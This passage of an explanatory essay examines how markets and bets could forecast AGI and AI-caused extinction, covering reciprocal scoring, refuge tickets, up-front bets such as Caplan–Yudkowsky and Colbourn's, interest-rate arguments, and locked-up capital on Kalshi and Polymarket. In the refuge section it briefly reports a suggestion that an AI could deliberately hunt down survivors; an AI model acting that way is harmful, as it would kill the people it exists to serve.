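Experiments give little reason to think such a market would be accurate. A simpler version closes at a random moment and pays the closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this version "a bubble without a fundamental value". Ahlstrom-Vij tested it in 2020 by having people bet play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and found it as accurate as an ordinary market. But so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have known which market they were in. In a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues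 with 78 people, three such designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

The best evidence for paying people to match opinions comes from reciprocal scoring, which doesn't use a market. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In a randomised test on questions with known outcomes, these forecasters were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and more accurate than people with no such reward. The organisers can pay without waiting for the outcome, even for a question about the next century.

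Karger and colleagues acknowledge that reciprocal scoring can fail. If forecasters expect each other to guess lazily, they can win by doing the same. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic scores best by copying its optimism. To reduce these problems, they would recruit people with strong records, whom the others expect to be careful and unbiased. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for some of its prizes, but a good record on elections and epidemics may not carry over to AI, and it will take a long time to find out. If humanity reaches 2100, the 0.4% forecast will have given that outcome a probability only about 1.03 times as high as the 3% forecast did.

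### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson wanted traders to hold something that stays useful until just before a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets* he imagined a shelter in a mine with years of food and power, whose residents would include forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. The operator would auction tickets for the amateurs' places years ahead, each valid for a particular period, and people could trade them. If traders came to think a disaster was more likely in a given month, the price of tickets for that month would rise. The tickets would offer a chance to survive, so they would be worth holding even if dollars became worthless.

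Ticket prices would also move with interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. Hanson's revised design in *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a resort, an equally spartan hotel nearby that offers little protection. He cites a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year. Traders would swap refuge tickets for resort tickets, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would measure the danger. Some tickets would be valid only if, for instance, a government had begun a particular geoengineering programme, and others only if it had not. A lower ratio for the first kind would mean that traders expected the programme to make a disaster less likely.

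The ratio depends on both the chance of a disaster and how much buyers value a place in the shelter. Suppose a week at the resort costs $300 and a refuge ticket trades for one and a half resort tickets. Buyers are then paying an extra $150 for protection. If they value a place during a disaster at $150,000, they think the chance is 1 in 1,000, but if they value it at $1.5 million, they think it is 1 in 10,000. A commenter under Hanson's post similarly objected that the price would reflect the end of the world "plus a lot of other stuff".

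Another commenter expected people in power to seize the tickets as soon as a crisis began. Hanson replied that the guards need only be reasonably likely to honour them. If holders expected a 50% chance of getting in under either policy, the extra price of a refuge ticket would fall by half in both cases, and comparing the policies would still work. But anyone estimating the actual probability of a disaster would need to know how likely the guards were to honour the tickets.

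Even with honest guards, a ticket helps only in a disaster that the shelter can withstand and that gives enough warning to get there. A pandemic might meet both conditions. The tournament's participants rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. A shelter would give little protection against that, so traders could become much more afraid of AI without paying more for a ticket.

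## Paying first: private bets and loans

Someone who expects the world to end can still gain from a bet if the other side pays her first. *Betting on bad futures* describes a version that the economist Garett Jones published in 2012. Alice thinks the world will end in about a year, and Bob does not. Bob gives Alice money today, which she can enjoy in the meantime, and she repays him with interest if the world doesn't end. An up-front bet is therefore a loan that the borrower doesn't expect to repay, and the interest determines how likely the catastrophe must be for her to gain.

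### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist who had won all his public bets, considered the fear of unfriendly AI fanciful. In January 2017, he paid Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for US inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, or if a person deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

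Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Suppose that Yudkowsky, if he were sure of surviving, would value $129 in 2030 as much as $100 in 2017, which is a real rate of 2%. If he puts the chance of doom at *p*, he expects to repay (1 − *p*) × $200. That is less than $129 only if *p* is above about 35%. More generally, for a borrower who repays *k* times the loan after *t* years and whose own rate is *r*, the bet is worth taking if

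*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> / *k*

This threshold assumes that he has no cheaper source of money. If a bank would lend him $100 at 2%, doom would cancel that debt too, and if the world survived he would owe $129 instead of $200. The bank loan would be better no matter how likely he thought doom was. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world. A pessimist with savings could spend those instead of taking the bet. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who has little left to spend and can't borrow at less than 5.5%.

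Yudkowsky also made the bet because he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view, so it does not show that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky.

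A commenter on the same post described a bet with no deadline. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. If nobody ever builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10.

### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn is the borrower in most of the later up-front bets on AI. He supports PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. He offered on X to take money from anyone who would accept twice as much back in five years. In almost a year he found one taker, for about $30. Then Vasco Grilo, who wanted to raise money for animal welfare charities, agreed to a larger bet, described in Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In 2025 another donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch in return for two later payments from Colbourn, each due only if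 more than a billion people are alive. Caplan then made a smaller bet, announced in Caplan (2026), *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

The last column uses the formula above with a real rate of 2%. For the 2025 bet, it assumes that the danger is the same in every month.

| Borrower and lender | Paid at once | Due later, adjusted for inflation | Real interest per year | Chance of doom needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
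| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 by January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| Colbourn and a donor, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 38% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 by January 2030 | at least 19% | at least 46% |

Three of the four bets double the lender's money, and the rate is higher in the later ones because the deadline is closer. The rise from 5.5% to about 20% therefore doesn't show that fear of AI has grown.

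Colbourn has said he thinks the chance of doom is 50% or 60%, which is above the thresholds, but that his main reason for betting was to show that he meant it. He had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Even at 15%, a €10,000 debt would have grown to only about €16,700 by January 2028, less than the €20,000 plus inflation that he owes Grilo. A crypto loan would also have required collateral, and few people would have heard about it.

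Caplan has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. But even a sincere pessimist may have reason not to borrow. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% also expects a 50% chance of surviving and having to repay the debt. And as a commenter under Grilo's post argued, an up-front bet helps a pessimist only if she plans to spend all her money before the debt falls due. Someone who will still have savings in 2030 could have spent those instead.

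### What the lender risks

The optimist's main risk is not being repaid. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, but he assumed a 10% loss because Colbourn might not pay in full. He expected a share fund to return 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. The bet therefore beats the fund on average if he has more than a 60% chance of receiving the €20,000. Caplan's longer bet leaves much less room for default. At 5% a year, his $100 would grow to about $189 by 2030, so he needs a 94% chance of being repaid to break even.

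The borrower may also die. Yudkowsky's main heir takes over the debt only if they inherit more than $200 from him. One reader of Caplan's post thought the bigger question was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle in 2030. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his belief in the danger. A borrower who becomes more certain that the world will end soon has less reason to save money for repayment, so the lender's risk can rise even if the world is safe. Colbourn insists he would pay, and says that people who destroy shared resources for short-term gain created the danger.

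An exchange would have trouble offering up-front bets to strangers. Polymarket can let anonymous traders bet with each other because it locks away the full dollar behind each pair of shares. In an up-front bet, the pessimist has to be able to spend the money, so the exchange can't hold it as collateral. Without collateral, the exchange would have to check every borrower's finances and pursue those who didn't pay. The money up front would also attract people who expected to die or go bankrupt before the deadline, whatever they thought about AI.

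A house could serve as collateral, since the owner can keep living in it. Several commenters on Grilo's post wanted to lend to Colbourn, and one would have bet up to $10,000 if a building secured the debt. But another participant had heard through a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract, which is why the 2025 bet is structured as a conditional gift. A pessimist who owns a house can also usually borrow against it from a bank at far less than 20% interest.

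Even if the exchange solved these problems, the bets would not produce a clear market price, because the price of each would depend on the borrower's finances as well as on the danger from AI. A lender selling a promise from Colbourn could not price it just by looking up what a stranger's promise had sold for.

### The Apocalypse Bet and interest rates

Yudkowsky had proposed a market in such loans in 2007 and called it the Apocalypse Bet. If he thought gold would become worthless in 2020 and you thought it would happen in 2030, you would pay him an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and he would then pay you two ounces a year until 2030. Anything that made gold worthless would count, including a friendly superintelligence. You would get back two ounces for each ounce ten years later, which is about 7% annual interest.

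Hanson replied that a market like this would only reproduce interest rates. Those rates combine people's preference for having things sooner with their beliefs about whether they will ever have to repay, and he saw no easy way to separate the two. An old man with no concern for his heirs would accept the same terms as someone who feared AI. Yudkowsky conceded the point. Another commenter noted that US government bonds maturing in 2027 paid only about 0.2 percentage points more than those maturing in 2017, and that bonds maturing in 2037 paid less than those maturing in 2027. He concluded that investors did not expect an apocalypse.

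Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, later developed that idea in detail. In a forum post in January 2023, they pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), their later paper, defines the good outcome as world economic growth above 30% a year and the bad one as extinction. The prospect of either should raise real rates, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead.

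A textbook formula, the Ramsey rule, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × growth + annual chance of extinction

Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, 2% growth implies a real interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would lower them and fast growth could move them either way.

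Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But no country in modern records has grown by close to 30% a year for long, so applying these results to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

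In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He took this as evidence against growth of 30% in the near future, but thought growth of 5% would be hard to detect. He said AI companies' borrowing for data centres was probably also pushing rates up, and that they would borrow if they expected large profits, even without explosive economic growth.

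It is hard to infer moderate probabilities from the rate. Suppose investors think there is a probability *q* that AI will make money useless before a 30-year bond matures, through either extinction or abundance. They will pay only 1 − *q* times as much for the bond, which raises its yield by about −ln(1 − *q*) / 30 a year. A 10% chance adds 0.35 percentage points, and even a 50% chance adds only 2.3. A real rate of 2.75% implies a chance of about 20% if the rate would have been 2% without AI, about 41% if it would have been 1%, and zero if it would have been 2.75% anyway. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI that precisely, and Hanson made much the same objection in 2007.

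### Could AI lower interest rates?

Some economists doubt that rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI creates new goods, people might want to save money to buy them.

In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). AI can shift wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, so people who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer even while the economy booms, which gives them more reason to save. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) instead assumes that each household's wealth when AI arrives decides how much automated labour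 it controls, and finds that the expectation of AI pushes one-year rates up to between 10% and 16%. Because different assumptions lead to opposite results, even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is uncertain.

The best direct evidence is hard to reconcile with the original argument. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner. In a simple model like Chow and colleagues', this would mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of extinction or abundance by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered the growth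 they expected. Signs of faster progress seem unlikely to have had either effect.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a different explanation, that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. Another puzzle, from Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

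According to Andrews and Farboodi, the latest version of Chow and colleagues' paper (June 2026) allows that investors may save more because AI makes the future uncertain, which would lower interest rates, and its appendix lists several models in which faster growth need not raise them. Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but their reaction can't yet be turned into a probability of AGI or doom.

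### Bets that pay afterwards

Most private bets on AI pay at the end, like the Kurzweil–Kapor bet of 2002. The Hanson–Fox bet of 2013, for $3,000 in a share index fund, is on whether the first dominant AGI will derive from emulations of human brains, and it has no deadline. The terms, given in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, void the bet if they make little sense when the time comes, for instance if nobody can say whether a machine's intelligence is general or which devices control which others, but the two men agreed to tolerate modest ambiguity. A few days later they added a scale for borderline cases, from a copy of the cell connections in one particular brain to the sort of algorithm found in AI journals.

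The voiding clause means the bettors don't have to settle a bet that nobody can judge, but it can change the odds. Suppose emulations have a 40% chance of coming first and other kinds of AI 60%, and in half the cases where another kind comes first, the world becomes too strange to judge the bet. The bet then stands in 70% of cases, and Hanson wins 40 out of every 70 that stand. Even stakes would favour him, even though emulations would probably not come first.

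People have made several more public bets on AI's progress since 2022. The last column shows the lowest chance of winning at which the person betting on rapid change would expect to break even, if money keeps its value.

| Who bets on rapid change, and against whom | What they need to happen | Stakes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two takers against Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022 | At least two listed milestones by the end of 2025 | Even | 50% |
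| Miles Brundage against Gary Marcus | AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% |
| Holden Karnofsky against Caplan | World product at least quadruples or halves from its 2024 level by the end of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen against Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, 2026 | US output per person rises at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

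Only the first bet, between Barnett and Besiroglu and their challengers, is over. Its milestones included a robot that could wash and put away dishes without breaking any, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. An update to Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* records that Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline. He thought he would very probably lose, and that if he won it would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett published his reasons, which a trader selling shares on an exchange would not have had to do, and those reasons are more useful to other forecasters than a change in price.

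It is harder to infer how confident each person is from the odds in a private bet. Marcus and Brundage say their 10 to 1 odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. Marcus can expect to gain on average if he thinks there is more than a 9% chance that AI will fall short, so he could hold almost any view and still accept. A reader on Econlib argued that such bets at least give pundits a track record. A track record takes time to build, though, and a single bet between two people doesn't show what anyone else believes.

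Private bettors can choose a judge they trust, even one with a stake in the bet. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan judges his own bet. He must count production that official statistics miss, such as factories that machines build in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky expects AI to cause something extreme but doesn't know whether it will be a boom or a collapse, so he wins if it causes either. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, no money changes hands, but a backup judge will still name the winner.

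The 2026 growth bet has the most careful terms, which the philosopher MacAskill and the economist Moll worked out in public on X over two days in August. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures output against its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't trigger a payout. Only humans count as people in "output per person", even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the first estimate of growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate.

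The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but MacAskill's side may need to be more confident than that. If explosive growth made each dollar worth half as much to them, they would need to put its chance above 33% to expect a gain from the bet.

The five have put $300,000 at risk, almost four times the $78,000 traded by June on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. They have deposited none of it, relying instead on each other's word and reputations, so Ho can keep his $200,000 invested until early 2034, when the final figures are due. Polymarket would have locked up the whole $300,000 from the first day.

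## Money tied up for years

If MacAskill, Moll and the other three had locked up the stakes of their growth bet for its seven and a half years, they would have given up about $103,000 in interest at 4% a year, roughly the yield on a one-year US Treasury bill in early 2025. Traders in any long contract face this cost, even if the wording is clear and the exchange is certain to pay.

### How far apart two traders must be

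Suppose Ann wants to bet that AGI will arrive within *T* years and Ben wants to bet that it won't. A YES share costs *p* dollars, and either of them could earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere. Ann puts the chance at *a*, so a YES share will pay her *a* dollars on average. Her *p* dollars would have grown to *p*(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> by the deadline, so she buys only if

*a* ≥ *p*(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>

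Ben puts the chance at *b* and pays 1 − *p* for a NO share. He buys only if

1 − *b* ≥ (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>

Adding the two conditions removes the price, because *p* and 1 − *p* add up to 1:

*a* − *b* ≥ (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1

The two sides of a bet together lock up a dollar and get a dollar back, so they lose the return it could have earned elsewhere. They trade only if they disagree enough for each to expect a profit after accounting for that loss. If the return is 4% a year, their probability estimates must differ by at least 4 percentage points for a one-year contract, 22 for five years and 48 for ten. If Ann thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years and Ben thinks 30%, their 40-point gap is too small for any price to suit them both. Beyond about 18 years, the required gap exceeds 100 points, so even two people certain of opposite outcomes could not both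 expect to profit.

Page and Clemen derive the same gap in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). The condition assumes that both traders hold their shares to the deadline and care only about their average winnings. Someone who expects to resell in a month gives up only a month's return. Ann may also wait less than Ben, because a contract on an AGI announcement can pay YES as soon as a company makes one.

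### The false floor

Now suppose everybody knows that the event is impossible. A NO share is then a promise of $1 in *T* years, and Ben should pay no more for it than (1 + *r*)<sup>−*T*</sup>, the sum that would grow to $1 elsewhere. He therefore stops buying NO once the YES price has fallen to

1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*T*</sup>

The price of a certain event has a matching ceiling. The table uses a 4% return.

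| Years to deadline | Gap needed between two traders | Floor for an impossible event | Ceiling for a certain event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 4¢ | 96¢ |
| 5 | 22 points | 18¢ | 82¢ |
| 10 | 48 points | 32¢ | 68¢ |

Tying up money also affects the prices of more likely events. If every trader agrees that something has a 10% chance of happening within five years, they will pay at most 8 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. The YES price could therefore stay anywhere between 8 and 26 cents without giving any of them a reason to trade.

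The floor is only the price at which traders stop wanting to buy NO shares. For the contract to trade there, somebody must want a YES share that everyone expects to be worthless.

Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 attracted such buyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people bet about $3.3 million on it, mostly on NO. Coinlive adds that YES peaked above 3% in April, and that the 5.5% annual gain went to those who bought NO at that point. In the spring of 2025, when a NO share cost 97.3 cents and had nine months to run, a commenter under Eric Neyman's post on the contract calculated its return at 3.6% a year, against about 4% on a Treasury bill. The formula gives a floor of 2.9 cents for nine months, slightly above the YES price of 2.7 cents.

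Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, explained in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) that YES buyers were betting that NO holders would later need cash for other bets. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* credits the idea to Neyman's friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader. Someone who bought YES at 3 cents could make 2 cents if an impatient NO holder later sold at 95 cents instead of waiting for the dollar. Something similar happened at the 2024 US election. The prices of near-impossible outcomes, such as Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, rose from about 0.3% in late October to 1.5% on election day because NO holders were selling to raise money.

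There are probably other reasons too. Polymarket pays traders to keep offers open, and when a price is below 10 cents, they must post offers on both sides to qualify, which rewards bidding on YES. Some buyers may have bought YES as a joke, and a few may have believed the event would happen.

The 2026 version gives a further check. Cryptonewz (2026) reported in February that the YES price had doubled. The passage of time can't explain that, because the floor falls every day. With 290 days left, Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* showed a price of 4 cents, when the floor was 3.1. By June, CryptoSlate's page on the same contract showed 2.1 cents, when the floor was between 2.0 and 2.3. The price moved away from the floor when people bought for other reasons, but it came back to roughly what a Treasury bill would imply. Insiders call the contract the "Jesus bond", according to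 PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know*.

### Kalshi's AGI prices

Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on open positions, so the price of a NO share there needs to rise only about half a percent a year to match a 4% return elsewhere. The next table shows the floor with and without that interest. The OpenAI prices come from Solflare (3 April 2026), and the "any company" prices come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (28 March).

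| Who announces AGI, and by when | Price of YES | Floor without interest | Floor with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 2027 | 15¢ | 2.9¢ | 0.4¢ |
| OpenAI, before 2028 | 26¢ | 6.6¢ | 0.9¢ |
| OpenAI, before 2030 | 44¢ | 13.7¢ | 1.9¢ |
| Any company, before 2029 | 56¢ | 10.3¢ | 1.4¢ |
| Any company, before 2030 | 57¢ | 13.7¢ | 1.9¢ |
| Any company, before 2031 | 62¢ | 17.1¢ | 2.4¢ |

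At 62 cents, waiting discourages YES buyers as well as NO buyers, so subtracting the floor from the price would be wrong. If all traders agreed on the chance and nobody earned interest, their estimate could be anywhere from 54% to 75%. With interest, it would be between 61% and 63%. Kalshi's prices may be wrong for many reasons, but for traders who receive the interest and would otherwise earn 4%, the wait accounts for very little of any error.

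In March, traders gave a 51% chance of an announcement before April 2028 but only 48% before July 2028, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. Trading costs, or last-trade prices that nobody was still offering, explain this better than locked-up money does. At those prices, someone could buy YES for July at 48 cents and NO for April at 49, and be sure of getting at least a dollar back for 97 cents by April 2028. That is a return of about 1.5% a year, too little to bother with, but Kalshi's interest would raise it to about 5%, more than a Treasury bill pays.

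Having money tied up also doesn't explain the steady price of Polymarket's OpenAI contract. The trader in the earlier example, who in June valued an 88-cent NO share at 93 cents, could expect a return of more than 10% a year, well above what he could earn on a safe investment.

### Are long-dated prices accurate?

Page and Clemen studied 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 and ran for about a month or more. Many of the markets were linked, such as those on each candidate for a single nomination, so Page and Clemen grouped the markets into 597 competitions and drew ten trades at random from each competition. They then compared the prices with how often the events happened.

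Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. The bias was stronger for trades made more than 100 days before the deadline.

Tied-up money can cause this bias because it discourages more people from buying the expensive side of a contract than the cheap side. Suppose money invested elsewhere would grow by 10% over the contract's life, and YES costs 80 cents. A buyer needs to put the chance of YES above 88%, 8 points over the price. A seller ties up only 20 cents and needs to put the chance below 78%, 2 points under the price. As long as plenty of people have estimates just above the price, more potential buyers than sellers drop out, and the price falls towards 50 cents.

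The theory doesn't explain all of the data. It predicts that nobody will pay more than the ceiling for a distant event, but traders did. Page and Clemen suggest that these people enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence what others saw. News also accumulates as a deadline approaches, which could make prices more accurate regardless of interest rates. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it returned 9.55% on average in the later half of their sample. Traders would pass up that return only if they wanted more than ordinary interest on their cash.

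Evidence from other exchanges is mixed. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* found that prices in 7,661 settled markets matched outcomes better as the end approached. Strelioff (2018) found the same favourite–longshot bias on the American site PredictIt, but mainly near expiry. The Intrade study is the best evidence that time matters, though its longest market ran for 649 days, less than two years. If the same bias affects Kalshi's AGI contracts, the price of 15 cents for OpenAI before 2027 is too high and the price of 62 cents for any company before 2031 is too low.

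### Interest and holding rewards

The most direct remedy is for the exchange to pay interest. Kalshi's rate started at 4.05%, according to its *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, and was 3.5% by November 2026. Kalshi pays interest on cash and on the market value of every position, including all of its AGI contracts. To earn interest, a customer must live in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250.

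A YES share and a NO share together earn 3.5 cents a year in interest. If traders could get 4% elsewhere, the interest replaces seven-eighths of the return they give up and reduces the gap they need by the same proportion, from 48 points to 6 on a ten-year contract. If they would otherwise have held a stock fund returning 7%, the interest replaces only half of the return they give up, and the gap they need on the same contract is 48 points even with interest included.

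Many small savers earn less than 4% on their cash. Interactive Brokers' *Interest Rates* shows that in November 2026 a customer with $5,000 in cash earned nothing at Interactive Brokers itself and between 0.01% and 0.05% at the big American banks and brokers. Such a customer would earn more by moving the money to Kalshi. Tying up money for years mainly hurts skilled traders, who have better uses for it. Page and Clemen point out that a trader who makes 2% on each bet can earn more than 10% from five bets in a row, and that a long contract stops her from doing so. Intrade's long-dated prices were biased even though it paid bank interest on balances above $20,000. Kalshi's long-dated contracts also compete with its own perpetual futures (contracts on bitcoin, gold or share indices that never expire), on which it has offered 7%, though only until the programme has paid out $7 million.

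Interactive Brokers pays a similar coupon on contracts listed on its ForecastEx exchange. The rate was 3.13% in July 2026 and 3.38% in November, according to Legal Sports Report's *Interactive Brokers Prediction Markets Review*. ForecastEx lists contracts on politics, economics, finance and climate, but none on AGI is known. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, by an adviser to a play-money site, says the coupon is set half a percentage point below the US central bank's rate. It puts the edge that a ten-year bet would still need over other investments at about 20%. Half a point compounds to only about 5% in ten years, so a 20% edge would be needed only if the alternative paid almost 2 points a year more than the coupon.

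Polymarket pays a "holding reward" on selected contracts, at 4% a year as of March 2026. It samples each account once an hour, values the shares at the midpoint price and pays out daily from its own treasury. The thirteen events that qualified covered American elections, whether five national leaders would leave office, and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None was about AI, so holders of the OpenAI contract received no reward.

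Both YES and NO shares earn the reward, so someone who holds 100 of each collects about $4 a year even with no opinion on the outcome. These holdings raise open interest but don't make the price more accurate.

### Funds, loans and shorter contracts

An exchange could also invest the stakes, as the Foresight Institute did with its index fund. Some commenters under Neyman's post preferred the S&P 500. Another wanted Treasury bills, so that a bet on an event would not also be a bet on shares, and traders who wanted more risk could borrow to buy shares separately.

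A third suggestion was to let a YES share and a NO share together cost less than a dollar. For a five-year contract at 4% interest, the pair would cost 82 cents, which the exchange could put in a bond that grows to $1. If traders thought the chance was 20%, YES would cost about 16 cents and NO about 66, and dividing the YES price by the total would give the 20%. This suits an event with a fixed date, such as an election, but an AGI announcement could come in the second year, when the bond would not yet be worth a dollar.

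Manifold has lent traders part of the mana in their open positions, on terms it has changed more than once. The loan lets a trader bet on a distant question without giving up all her other bets, and she repays it when she sells her position or the market resolves. Manifold can do this at little cost because it issues the mana. A real-money exchange would have to find dollars to lend, and would lose them if a borrower lost both the original bet and whatever she had bought with the loan. A bank might lend against NO shares in the Jesus contract, as one commenter proposed, because their payout is almost certain. A share in AGI before 2031 could easily become worthless, so a careful lender would advance only a small part of its price.

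Exchanges can also replace a long contract with successive short ones. Polymarket in effect did this by listing an OpenAI contract for 2025 and then one for 2026. Each ties up money for little more than a year, but neither gives a price for 2030. Kalshi's series does, though anyone who bets on the distant dates still has to wait for them.

A trader can profit from the chain of one-year contracts described earlier if the price moves gradually towards the right value, but not if it stays where it is. For example, if she thinks AGI by 2031 has a 40% chance, buys at 10 cents and next year's contract opens at 20, she has doubled her money, even though the price is still only half of what she thinks it should be.

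### Do shorter or interest-paying contracts trade more?

Tied-up money doesn't seem to be the main reason AGI contracts are thinly traded. Polymarket's current one runs for only fourteen months, yet by June it had attracted just $78,000. On the same exchange, Struct showed $3.15 million on whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company on 30 June. The nearly $10 million in bets on the latest OpenAI model came in a single week, according to The Information. Those contracts settle sooner, which surely helps. But the Jesus contract for 2026 has the same deadline as the AGI contract and paid no holding reward, and Polyguana showed $43.8 million of volume on it, about 560 times as much. A wait of a year or so evidently doesn't keep traders away when they have another reason to trade.

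Paying interest hasn't led to much trading in distant contracts either. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* describes a Kalshi contract for 2030 with only a few thousand dollars in trades and open offers, although Kalshi was apparently already paying interest. The contract on Elon Musk visiting Mars before August 2099 has attracted somewhat more trading. It could end much sooner, because under the rules in *kalshi scraper* NO wins if Musk dies first. Without interest, even two people completely certain of opposite outcomes shouldn't trade a contract that lasts until 2099, so interest may help explain the trading, along with the chance to resell and the fun of betting on Musk.

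A fair test would compare similar contracts with and without interest. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket offers a good comparison, because Kalshi pays interest on all its contracts and Polymarket chose to pay it on subjects that were likely to be popular anyway. The spread between bids and offers gives a rough idea of how much waiting matters. *Finding the Edges of Prediction Markets* measured spreads in January 2026 and found a median of about 2% on Polymarket and 9% on Kalshi, which lists more obscure contracts. A trader who buys and then sells across a 9% spread loses more than she would by forgoing 4% annual interest for two years. On such a contract, finding someone who will trade at a fair price matters more than earning interest.

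## Who would trade, and who supplies the liquidity

One trader's gain on an AGI contract is another's loss. Someone who has studied the question can therefore profit only if other people keep trading at worse prices than hers. *WTF Is Going On*, a newsletter post, calls finding "a proper pool of losers" the core problem of the business. Futurism's *Crowd Control* reports a study from London Business School and Yale in which about 3% of accounts dominate the markets and the rest roughly break even or lose.

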